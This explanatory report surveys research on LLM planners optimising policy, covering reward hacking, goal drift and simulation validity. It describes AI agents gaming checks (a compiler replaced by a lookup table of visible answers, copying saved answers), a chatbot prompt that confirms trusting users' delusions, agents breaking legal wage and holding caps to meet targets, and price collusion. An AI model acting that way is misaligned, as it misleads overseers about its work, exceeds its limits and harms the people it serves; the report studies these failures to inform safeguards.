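Suppose a program draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. These averages follow from Wahi's numbers:

| Answers drawn | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
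| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The program usually finds the excellent answer C with ten draws, but with a thousand it almost always finds E, which is nearly worthless. A council that checked true quality only in a short pilot would conclude that the score worked.

In a second version, Wahi gives the highest score to the worst answer, A, which is also the most common. Selection then lowers quality from the second draw onwards, without raising it first. A bad score can therefore lower quality even when a planner makes only familiar proposals.

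### An author that marks its own essays

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed this kind of failure in language models revising essays. The same model served as author and judge, starting from 23 college application essays written by people. In each round, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 on written criteria and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. Each essay went through five rewrites.

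The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the versions by the same criteria. Three people scored each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series. As a control, a separate copy of the judge scored each version without seeing the earlier rounds.

With GPT-3.5, the scores from the judge in the loop began close to the human scores and then rose well above them, while the human scores fell for the last version. The separate copy's scores stayed close to the human scores, so the model could judge the essays reasonably well when it had not taken part in revising them.

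The gap appeared when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. That is plausible, but each setting had only 23 essays, so the study could have missed a moderate gap when the two roles saw different numbers of rounds.

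The judge's scores and the human scores agreed most on grammar, where both rose steadily. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off or fell. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose again for later versions.

The LLM Economist has a similar arrangement, since one model plays both the planner and the taxpayers.

Another 2024 experiment, *Honesty to Subterfuge*, found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could learn to game their tasks by repeatedly reflecting on earlier attempts in the prompt. Previous work had produced such behaviour by training models on a series of gameable tasks.

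### Programs that pass the visible tests

The problem is easier to measure in software, where researchers can compare a program's score with how it works in realistic use. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints an earlier study in which three models spent 100 steps improving each program. On KernelBench, the score was the speed of a small program for graphics chips, and the real test was whether it made training a whole neural network faster. On ALE-Bench, which contains scheduling, packing and similar problems, the score came from a few public cases and the real test used the full hidden set.

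In 73.8 per cent of KernelBench optimisations and 46.8 per cent of ALE-Bench ones, the score rose without any real gain. On KernelBench, the share of tasks that seemed to improve exceeded the share that really improved by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100.

Some of these examples may be disappointing results rather than exploits. If a small program takes 1 per cent of training time, doubling its speed saves only half a per cent, which measurement error could hide. The ALE-Bench figure also includes ordinary overfitting to a few public cases, which using more cases could reduce.

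SpecBench contains 30 larger tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system. The agent can run tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests combine the features in ways the instructions already require, so a correct program should pass both. In one run, an agent wrote a database that passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. It could join tables and group rows but could not group rows by a column from a joined table.

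Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. The gap also tended to grow with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More steps did not reliably close the gap.

The most extreme case involved a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own program then looked up the answers in that table, passing 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The loop selected the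 table because its visible score was higher.

Such blatant exploits were rare. In most failures, as with the database, the parts worked alone but not together. Policies can fail in the same way. Suppose that for each extra pound a household earns, it pays 30p in tax and loses 40p in benefits and 35p in heating subsidy. Each rule may look reasonable, but together they leave the household 5p poorer. A loop that scored the three rules separately would miss this.

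Better tests helped in some cases. When Zhao and colleagues added combinations of features to the visible tests, the gap for a database fell from 35 to 9 points. It rose by 25 points for the compiler and barely changed for several other tasks.

Asking the models to check themselves also had mixed results. In the earlier study, they reviewed their progress for signs of exploitation after every apparent improvement. The share of false gains fell from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent on KernelBench but rose from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent on ALE-Bench.

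### Judges that reward the wrong thing

Rulebooks and policies rarely come with tests a computer can run, so another model may have to judge them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven ways scoring failed during months of improving prompts for contract review, legal compliance and code assessment.

In one case, the judge was more likely to accept explanations that contained certain technical terms. The loop rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation included them. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent was no more precise at identifying defects.

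In another case, the loop was meant to improve a prompt for rating code from 1 to 5. It replaced all the rating criteria with a placeholder, and the model stopped producing usable ratings. The scoring program filled in a 3 whenever a rating was missing. Since most reference ratings were near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop adopted the broken prompt.

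A wrong reference answer did more direct harm. A data import error had marked a contract as acceptable although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the loop treated this as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from the prompt. A planner that learned from faulty records of benefit fraud could drop a useful safeguard in the same way.

Agents also found saved answers in their working folders and copied them. They scored 100 per cent on a set of 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1 per cent without access to files. One faulty case revealed the copying, because its official answer was so unreasonable that no honest analysis would have produced it. Wahi now plants such cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

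Rewriting the judge's instructions did not help much. Four rounds of stricter definitions and extra checks failed to raise its agreement with the reference ratings above the original 46.3 per cent. When the judge then had to write its reasons before its score, agreement rose from 42.6 per cent in the previous round to 51.9 per cent. That was five more of the 54 code folders than in the previous round, and three more than with the original instructions. People had rated only 15 of the folders, and a model calibrated on their ratings rated the rest.

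Wahi argues that fixed checks should be decisive because, unlike a judge, they aren't affected by persuasive wording. The resulting system rejects any change that breaks the required output format, adds too many examples or tells the agent to read files. A second model reviews the remaining changes, but it can't overrule a rejection. The system then retests the agent and reverses any change that lowers its pass rate.

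The published record gives this argument limited support. In about 50 rounds, the safeguards intervened 13 times. In six cases, a change had passed both the fixed checks and the reviewing model but did worse when retested; one reduced the pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. In two others, a change broke a limit on examples that the model writing the changes had not been told about. The 13 also include the ruined rating prompt, which, by Wahi's own account, the system had adopted before a person noticed. Retesting caught six of the 13 problems, but it relies on the same kind of score that the loop exploited elsewhere.

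### When one group pays for another's gain

A score can be accurate for some people and wrong for others, and a loop may then raise the score by treating them differently. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested this with simulated users who asked whether a delusional idea was true, for example that a black car was following them everywhere. Half of the users trusted AI uncritically and half were sceptical, and the prompt included summaries of past conversations that showed which type each user was. The score rewarded sensible answers to sceptical users but agreement with trusting ones.

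When GEPA was used to improve the chatbot's instructions, the highest-scoring version told the chatbot to judge how trusting the user was, confirm the beliefs of trusting users and gently correct sceptical ones. This version scored 0.83, but its true quality was 0.46, and the chatbot endorsed the false beliefs of 92 per cent of trusting users.

The two averages also show roughly how each group fared. Let s be the quality of answers to sceptical users, t the quality of answers to trusting users, and a how strongly the chatbot agreed with trusting users, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

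(s + a)/2 = 0.83 and (s + t)/2 = 0.46.

Since a can't exceed 1, s must be at least 0.66 and t at most 0.26. Anyone who surveyed only the sceptical users would have found decent service.

Biddulph and Carroll gave the loop a lot of help in finding this strategy by telling it to look for exploits and showing it answers from a model trained on the same score. Without that help, it found the strategy much less often, and only one run exploited the score in more than 60 per cent of possible cases. It needed no help to exploit an easier flaw, in which the score rewarded the chatbot for copying wrong answers hinted at in multiple-choice questions.

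Training may be better than prompting at finding loopholes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning exploited loopholes in social regulations without being told to look for them. According to Wahi, training was better at this than methods that do not update the weights.

People whose outcomes the score leaves out entirely are at even greater risk. Suppose 100 buyers value a product at amounts spread evenly between £0 and £10, and each unit costs £2 to make. At a price of £4, 60 people buy it, the sellers earn £120, and the buyers get £180 more in value than they pay. At £6, the sellers earn £160 and the buyers' net benefit falls to £80. A loop that scores only profit would treat the price rise as a £40 gain, although buyers lost £100.

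*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested whether better prompts would lead sellers to collude. GPT-5.2 played two competing sellers with one product each. Over 30 periods, each seller set its price after seeing its own results and the rival's past prices, but the two could not exchange messages. After each round of four markets, a model rewrote the strategic advice that both sellers received, aiming to raise their total profit. There were three rewrites.

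Even without the advice, the sellers charged more than the competitive price, at which neither could gain by changing its own price alone. After the third rewrite, their prices were steadier, and each seller's profit was closer to what its product would earn if one company controlled both (p = 0.03). Their total profit did not change significantly. They behaved similarly in four new markets. The advice was to keep a stable discount relative to the rival, avoid identical prices and follow gradual price increases.

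Prices above the competitive level hurt buyers, but Tian did not measure by how much. The results do not show that the rewrites made buyers worse off, since the sellers were already overcharging and total profit hardly changed. The evidence for steadier collusion is weak because it comes from four training markets and one significant result among several comparisons. Both sellers also used the same advice, written by a model with access to both sellers' records, which real competitors would not normally share.

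The sellers could still reasonably call the loop a success, since it was scored on profit, which is what they wanted. Whether the score was wrong depends on whose goal it was meant to serve. A council that surveyed only homeowners could harm tenants in the same way while reporting steady progress.

Several loops can also cause harm together when each would be safe alone. Manheim calls this accidental steering. Suppose a river can supply 100 units of water a day before fish begin to die, and planners in five towns each raise their town's use to 25 units. A town that tested its plan while the others used little water would find no damage, but together the five towns take 125 units.

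### What more measures and outside checks can fix

Reporting several measures can show a planner where its policy is failing, as the four social measures did in some of Gallego's runs. But if the loop adds the measures together, the total is another single score with its own errors. A minimum standard may protect people better. If the council in the heating example had accepted only options that kept the comfort of the worst-off tenth at 40 or more, it would have chosen the 40 per cent subsidy.

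But the council would need to measure that comfort reliably. In a survey of 40 households, the worst-off tenth is four households, so one unusual answer could decide whether a policy passes. A planner could also meet the standard by helping the households most likely to be surveyed.

In loops where a model is the judge, Wahi distinguishes between testing on new cases and scoring with new judges. New cases can expose an agent that memorised the old ones, but not a trick that fools the judge every time. A second judge may catch that trick, but a panel of judges that all favour the same long or familiar-sounding answers can agree and still be wrong.

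A judge also does better if it works out its own answer before reading the candidate's. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that this reduced the rate at which a judge accepted wrong answers from 71.9 to 1.2 per cent. The experiment trained models through self-play instead of changing their prompts, but a judge would have the same weakness in a prompt loop. The method suits questions with a correct answer. A judge can't work out the right heating subsidy in advance, so the council needs the loop to find it.

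People can read what a prompt loop has learned, which is an advantage over training. Biddulph and Carroll had a model edit the finished prompts to remove exploitative instructions, which raised true quality and reduced exploitation. For the multiple-choice questions and the delusional ideas, giving the editor a general definition of reward hacking worked about as well as describing the specific trick. The general definition was much less effective in a word puzzle where the chatbot scored better by hiding flaws in its answers. Exploitation in the puzzle fell from 47 to 25 per cent with the specific description, but only to 43 per cent with the general definition.

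A council could similarly delete a rule that favours households likely to complain. Reading the rules helps less when the harm comes from several of them combined, as with the household that loses 105p for every extra pound.

The most direct check is to measure the goal itself, even if this is too slow or expensive for every round. The council could put thermometers in the homes of its worst-off residents and keep the readings out of the planner's prompt. The readings would show if these homes stayed cold while the comfort score rose. Like fresh test items, they would stop being an independent check once the council used them to choose among policies.

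## Does the planner keep its goal over a long run?

Recent language models usually keep to a stated goal when other people argue against it, but many lose it when their prompt contains a long record of an agent pursuing a different goal. The evidence comes from simulated investment funds, hospital queues and simple resource games. No study seems to have measured goal drift in a model that plans for a population.

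A planner that has drifted pursues something other than its score, such as steady spending, even while the score falls. This differs from score hacking, in which the planner still pursues the score.

### Measuring drift against a baseline

An agent may serve its goal badly from the first day because it lacks skill, so a measure of drift needs a comparison. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They compared each run with a baseline run, in which the same model had the same goal but no pressure and no earlier history. Their score for drift through actions is

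GD = max(0, φ_b − φ_e),

where φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in the baseline run, and φ_e is the same share in the run under study. If the shares are 80 and 60 per cent, the drift score is 0.2. A second score covers inaction. It compares how much of the final portfolio still consists of stocks that the agent should have sold.

The formula replaces negative values with zero, so chance alone produces a small positive drift score. If the two shares differ only at random, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average score is 0.04 instead of 0, which is much smaller than most of the scores below.

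### The investment fund

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as stock-trading agents, with 20 runs per setting. Every quarter, the agent receives a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts. It can look up each company's carbon emissions, then buy and sell. Its instructions name one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. The fast-growing companies are all heavy polluters, so no purchase serves both goals.

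In one experiment, agents given the goal of either profit or lower emissions faced 30 quarters of pressure towards the other goal. For example, a pension fund might complain by email that green investing was costing its retirees money. No message told the agent to change its goal, but once it gave way, news articles praised the new direction. With a plain statement of the goal, agents drifted further from profit (final drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93) than from lower emissions (0.25 to 0.37). Among agents given the profit goal, the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest.

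Drift almost disappeared when the instructions added that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other one. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from ambiguous instructions, since a manager told only to maximise profits could reasonably think that the investors' wishes count too.

The other main experiment gave the agent a temporary goal. It had to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to minimising emissions and sell its polluting stocks. The researchers set the fund to reach that amount after between 2 and 64 quarters, and measured drift over the next 10. This time, despite the emphatic instructions, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and drift grew with the length of the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters even without hostile emails.

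Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, some with more than 100,000 tokens of context, and was only slightly slow to sell old stocks in the hardest runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku also bought the right stocks when there were no hostile emails, but it kept more of the wrong ones when the temporary phase was longer. A planner could similarly write good new rules while leaving a harmful old subsidy in place.

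The 20 runs of each setting all continued from the same recording of the temporary phase, so they show only how one history affected a model. Another history might have led to more or less drift.

### Past choices as examples

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues changed what the model received in place of its record of the temporary phase.

| Replacement | Result |
|---|---|
| One message of equal length that repeats a single token | Much less drift on almost every measure |
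| The same incoming messages, with meaningless replies from the agent | Drift rose with the number of replies |
| Another model's record | GPT-4o mini drifted less with Sonnet's record, and Sonnet drifted more with GPT-4o mini's |
| No record, but the same portfolio | Almost no drift in purchases, and no clear rise with the length of the phase |

The results suggest that the agents were copying their earlier behaviour, and that a long prompt does little harm by itself. The test with meaningless replies is the weakest evidence, because an agent that copies nonsense can't use its tools and so gets the maximum drift score without pursuing any other goal. Most of the differences in the test with swapped records were not statistically significant. The last test, which removed the examples but kept the portfolio, is more direct, and most of the drift went away.

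Models copy mistakes too. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports a similar effect in the text game ALFWorld. Adding failed actions to the history lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than adding neutral turns of the same length.

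This is a problem for any loop that includes its own history in the prompt, because each past policy is both evidence about what works and an example of what the planner does. If the planner has chosen an 80 per cent subsidy for forty rounds and scored poorly, the prompt contains strong evidence against that subsidy but also forty examples of choosing it.

A simple invented model shows how the examples could outweigh the goal. Suppose the planner's next subsidy is

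x_(t+1) = w · g + (1 − w) · x̄_t,

where g is the subsidy that the goal calls for, x̄_t is the average of the past subsidies in the prompt, and w is the weight on the goal. Let g be 40 per cent and w be 0.2, and suppose the planner has chosen 80 per cent for 50 rounds. Its next proposal is 72 per cent. If the prompt keeps the full history, the planner still proposes about 71 per cent ten rounds later. If the prompt contains only the latest round, it is down to 44 per cent by then.

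Arike and colleagues note that the same habit can help an agent keep its goal under steady pressure, because the agent repeats its early, correct decisions. Copying earlier decisions does harm when they were wrong or when the situation requires a change.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

Newer models drift much less under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund experiment with profit as the goal. GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 quarters of hostile messages, while every newer model tested showed little or no drift.

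The researchers then took a record of 30 quarters in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for 10 more. In a harder version, the record contained 32 quarters under a temporary emissions goal, followed by 10 in which GPT-4o mini should have returned to pursuing profit. A third test used the model's own record. After the model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers changed its goal to emissions by rewriting the instructions at the top of the prompt.

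| Model | After GPT-4o mini's 30 quarters | After its 42 quarters | After its own 15 quarters, with a new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept the goal | Recovered fully | Switched |
| GPT-5-mini | Kept the goal | Did not reliably recover | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Usually knew the goal, followed it imperfectly | Did not reliably recover | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Usually knew the goal, followed it imperfectly | Did not reliably recover | Usually switched |
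| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Did not reliably recover | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Did not reliably recover | Kept the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Did not reliably recover | Kept the old goal |

The last column matters to a council that changes its priorities after an election, because rewriting the first line of the prompt may not be enough if the rest is still full of the old priorities.

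After the longer record, most models identified the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but did not sell the stocks they had inherited. Qwen made the same mistake in a run without GPT-4o mini's record. It described two low-emission stocks from its own temporary phase as prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, since the instructions required the agent to use its whole budget. The models may also have been too cautious about selling without an order. The score is based on the current portfolio, so it doesn't distinguish drift from excessive caution.

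The 30-quarter test also used a single record from GPT-4o mini, with ten runs per model. A different record could change the models' ranking, and all the models tested predate the strongest ones of late 2026.

To try to fix this, the researchers added a sentence to the instructions saying that the budget included money already invested. GPT-5-mini, which had pursued the goal imperfectly, then pursued it consistently. The other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse.

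How well a model obeyed its instructions in a test did not predict whether it would drift. When a user's message directly contradicted the instructions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the instructions in every run. Qwen followed them the next most often, yet it readily adopted inherited drift. Both versions of Gemini usually followed the user, although they had switched goals reliably when the instructions changed.

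Inherited drift was also much weaker in a second setting, a hospital queue. The agent was instructed to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, but also received news of deaths and warnings of prosecution. Drift here meant treating the sickest patients first, so keeping the goal was not necessarily better. Only Qwen drifted notably after taking over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had been under this pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect drift was weaker because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund.

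The content of a goal may affect how well a model keeps it. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that programming agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted drifting from those values. Violations tended to increase over time, especially under pressure. A planner told to cut support for poor households might therefore drift more than one told to protect them, though nobody has tested this.

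### Several needs at once

A planner usually has to track several objectives at once, such as comfort, cost and the state of the housing stock. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on small tasks with several objectives, with ten runs of 100 steps per model. The prompt contained the full history and a separate score for each objective.

In one task, the agent had to keep two needs near a target of 100 by choosing how much to consume for each. It earned 1 point for every unit consumed, but when a need was more than 10 from the target, it lost 10 points for each unit of distance. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both needs well for about 40 steps, then kept consuming for the second until that need was more than 200 above its target. In another run, it consumed larger and larger amounts, and at step 99 it earned 325 points for consumption but lost about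 110,000 for excess. Overconsuming can't be reward hacking here, because it made the score far worse.

Both models handled a single need well, so they evidently understood the idea of a target, but they had trouble when there were two. In another task, they divided 10 units per step between two stocks of goods, with diminishing returns for each. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split but soon gave everything to the first stock, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. An even final balance would have earned about a third more from the harvest, before counting the penalty for imbalance. A hint in the instructions to balance the two helped but did not prevent such failures.

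The third task was to manage a renewable resource. Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed regrowth, while GPT-4o mini often took too little. At the end of one run, GPT-4o mini was still repeating the amounts 2, 3 and 4, with the stock at its maximum of 20. By the task's growth formula, it could have taken 5 at every step without reducing the stock.

One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest is that the models were imitating their own recent actions. They found these patterns by reading the logs and did not report failure rates. Both models are small and old, and they answered with only numbers, so reasoning models might do much better.

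Newer models also break limits when a target becomes hard to reach. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) ran eight models on two tasks for 30 periods, with a memory of earlier periods. In one task, the agent managed investments with a cap on any single holding. In the other, it set wages above a legal minimum of 2,320 yuan. The performance target became harder every ten periods, and in the last ten the target for wage costs was 2,200 yuan, which no legal wage could meet. The table shows the percentage of decisions that broke the limit.

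| Model | Investments, periods 11–20 | Investments, periods 21–30 | Wages, periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 45 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 93 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 97 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90 | 77 | 70 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 60 | 100 |

No model broke either rule in the first ten periods, or the wage rule in the first twenty. In a control experiment where the target stayed at its initial level, no model broke a rule in any of the 30 periods, so a long run alone did not cause violations. The agents broke the rules once following them conflicted with the target, which is different from goal drift because their instructions had changed. The researchers could have tested whether the history contributed by giving the final target to an agent with no history.

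In separate one-off tests, every model refused when a user asked it to exceed the cap on holdings. But when given only a target for returns, two models exceeded the cap in over 90 per cent of cases. A council therefore can't assume that a planner that refuses an improper request will also respect the cap when pursuing a target.

Long runs can also fail without any clear pressure. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, and the models rarely recovered. The failures had no clear link to the context window filling up.

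### Reminders, shorter histories and fresh starts

Checking that the goal is still in the prompt does not show that the planner is still pursuing it. At the end of one run in the fund experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku described both phases of its instructions correctly, then stated that it was now maximising performance alone. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. Honesty, clarity and curiosity remained among their stated values, even in a run with over 100 revisions. This is encouraging for loops that edit the planner's prompt, but Stroganov measured only what the prompts contained, not how the models behaved.

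Restating the goal has the best support, provided the reminder is short. The emphatic instructions in the fund experiment appeared only once, at the start. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested reminders at every step, using a small Qwen model that numbered the records in a long list. Serval altered one of the model's past answers so that the count was 10 too high. The error persisted in all 20 runs without a reminder, but when the correct count appeared before every message, the model recovered within two steps in all 20.

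In all eight runs that repeated the full rules before every step, the model made mistakes within 25 steps when spotting duplicate records. The experiment concerns counting, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a planner keeps its goal. It suggests repeating one line, such as "keep the worst-off tenth warm", rather than the whole policy manual.

Sinha and colleagues found that shortening the history, which removes old examples, reduced the effect of past errors. Asking the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem. But a shorter history also discards evidence that a planner needs when its scores are noisy. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that summarising an agent's history can silently delete its operator's rules, especially local rules of the kind that safety tests rarely cover. A minimum comfort level set by one council is a rule of this kind. Keeping the exact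 wording of the rules outside the summary is a simple defence, but it works only for rules that someone has written down.

The evidence for starting afresh comes mainly from the test in which Arike and colleagues cleared the context but kept the portfolio. *AgentRewind* (2026) offers partial support, since agents on other long tasks succeeded more often when they could return to an earlier checkpoint and try another route. A council that restarts its planner can't return the town to an earlier state, so the new planner would still inherit the old budget commitments.

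Another option is to have a second model monitor the planner. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains such a supervisor to detect and correct drift during a run, because much effort may be wasted before a check at the end. The paper argues that drift is hard to notice because it builds up from actions that each look plausible.

A fresh copy of the planner could also be the missing baseline. Every 20 rounds, the council could give the copy the same instructions, the current state of the town and the table of past policies and scores, but none of the planner's earlier reasoning or correspondence. The council would then compare several proposals from the planner with several from the copy, since even identical prompts produce different answers. A consistent difference would show that the omitted text was influencing the planner. The comparison would not show which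 proposals were better, and it would miss any drift that both had picked up from the table.

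## Would gains in a simulated population carry over to real people?

Some of the gains made in simulation would probably carry over to real people, but the evidence does not show how much. Researchers have mostly tested whether simulated people behave as real people did under past policies, but a planner needs to know how people would respond to an untried policy.

A simulator's errors cause systematic errors in the score, which a loop can exploit. Suppose a council uses a simulated town to decide where to park a mobile advice van. The simulation predicts 300 visitors a day in the main square and 150 in a side street, but the real numbers would be 180 and 220. The loop would wrongly choose the square, and rerunning the simulation with new random seeds would give the same result, because every simulated resident has the same liking for famous places. These numbers are invented, but Bougie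 and Watanabe (2025, *CitySim*) found this bias in their simulation of Tokyo. Their agents favoured well-known and branded places, and the simulation sometimes put too few people in small streets.

### One model as planner and population

Such errors are harder to notice when one language model plays both the planner and the population, as Llama did in the tax simulation, because both have the same expectations about people. A council could test for this by having a different model play the residents. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows how much the choice of model can matter. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers could supply it at costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The three best trades create a total gain of 70 + 45 + 5 = 120. Chupilkin kept these numbers fixed and varied the trading rules and the model that played the traders.

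The table shows the percentage of the possible gain that traders achieved, averaged over ten markets of five periods each. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and a program matches them. In the posted markets, one side names prices and the other accepts or passes. In a continuous auction, traders arrive one at a time and can accept a standing offer or make their own. In bargaining, random pairs each propose a price.

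| Trading rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Sellers post prices | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Buyers post prices | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Continuous auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Bargaining in pairs | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

A loop choosing between the last two rules would pick the auction if it used any of three models and bargaining if it used Gemini, each time by at least 26 points. The call market came first with three models and second with Claude, so that result deserves more trust. But all four models could share a bias, and Chupilkin did not run the markets with people.

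The rules also affected how buyers and sellers split the gains. Buyers received 83.7 per cent when sellers posted prices, but 14.3 per cent when buyers posted them. A simulation that is wrong about a detail such as who posts prices could therefore mislead a planner about which group a policy helps.

### When people respond to the rule itself

Robert Lucas warned that patterns in past data may not hold after a reform. This warning, known as the Lucas critique, also applies to fixed elasticities in Saez's tax formula. The classic example is the Phillips curve, which linked high inflation to low unemployment and seemed to let governments accept more inflation in return for more jobs. But once people expect higher inflation, they demand higher wages to match, and the extra jobs disappear. Lucas also argued that a model's success in short-term forecasting doesn't show that it can evaluate a new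 policy.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes a possible exception. If a policy change is small enough, the public may take a long time to notice it, and estimates from past data may stay valid in the meantime. This is an argument for a planner to move in small steps. However, a loop that takes twenty small steps in the same direction produces a large reform, which people will eventually notice.

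*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that simulated people based on language models are less exposed to the Lucas critique than older simulated agents, because they can think about a new rule instead of following a fixed one. That is an advantage, but for gains to carry over, they also have to reach the conclusions that real people would. The same paper warns that a model told to answer as a certain kind of person may produce a caricature.

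*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that language-model agents mind losses less than people do and place less value on future rewards. If a council offered loans for insulation that pays for itself over ten years, simulated residents might turn down a scheme that real residents would accept, and the loop would drop it.

### Checks against real behaviour

Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, compared simulated residents of the United Arab Emirates with records of movement during the Covid-19 pandemic. A "digital twin" here means a virtual copy of a population. This one had ten personas, played by Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. For each date, the model received the persona and a rating of how strict the restrictions were, and gave the probability of six activities. The researchers averaged the answers to get p̄ and converted them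 into a forecast,

ŷ = α · p̄ + β,

with limits on how high or low it could go. They fitted α and β separately for each activity, using data from April 2020 to March 2021, and tested the forecasts on ten dates from October 2021 onwards.

The baseline was gradient boosting, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees. The table shows the root-mean-square error, √(average of (ŷ − y)²), where ŷ is the predicted percentage change in movement since before the pandemic and y is the actual change.

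| Activity | Gradient boosting | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| Shops and recreation | 23.17 | 14.42 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.31 | 45.67 |
| Parks | 28.05 | 18.91 |
| Public transport | 38.72 | 52.55 |
| Workplaces | 70.45 | 7.55 |
| Staying at home | 6.13 | 15.41 |
| Average | 32.47 | 25.75 |

The twin's average error was 20.7 per cent lower than gradient boosting's, but it did worse on three of the six activities. Its lead depends entirely on workplaces, since its average error over the other five activities was 29.4, compared with 24.9 for gradient boosting. Gradient boosting's error of 70 points on workplaces suggests that it was not working properly there. Koaik and colleagues describe a simpler baseline, which repeats the previous day's figure, but give no results for it.

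The fitted conversion mattered most, and without it the average error rose to 78.32. Relying on it is a weakness for policy planning, because α and β come from behaviour under old policies and may change under a new one. When the researchers simulated other levels of restriction for one day in April 2020, the predicted share of people staying at home was 73 per cent under looser rules, 93 per cent under the actual ones and 95 per cent under the strictest. The direction is plausible, but there is no record of what people would have done under the looser rules.

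In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of simulating infections and unemployment in New York City. In the first, GPT-3.5 made decisions for 300 individual people, and the researchers scaled up the results to the whole city. In the second, they grouped 8.4 million simulated people by traits such as age and income. They asked the model several times whether a person of each type would work or isolate, and used the share of "yes" answers as a probability for everyone in the group. The third used hand-written rules for all 8.4 million people and no language model. Both language-model designs could make 300 queries per step.

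| Design | Unemployment, mean squared error | Infections, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides for each group | 24.59 | 95.17 |
| Hand-written rules | 41.05 | 2,914.73 |
| Model decides for 300 individuals | 56.98 | 4,311.70 |

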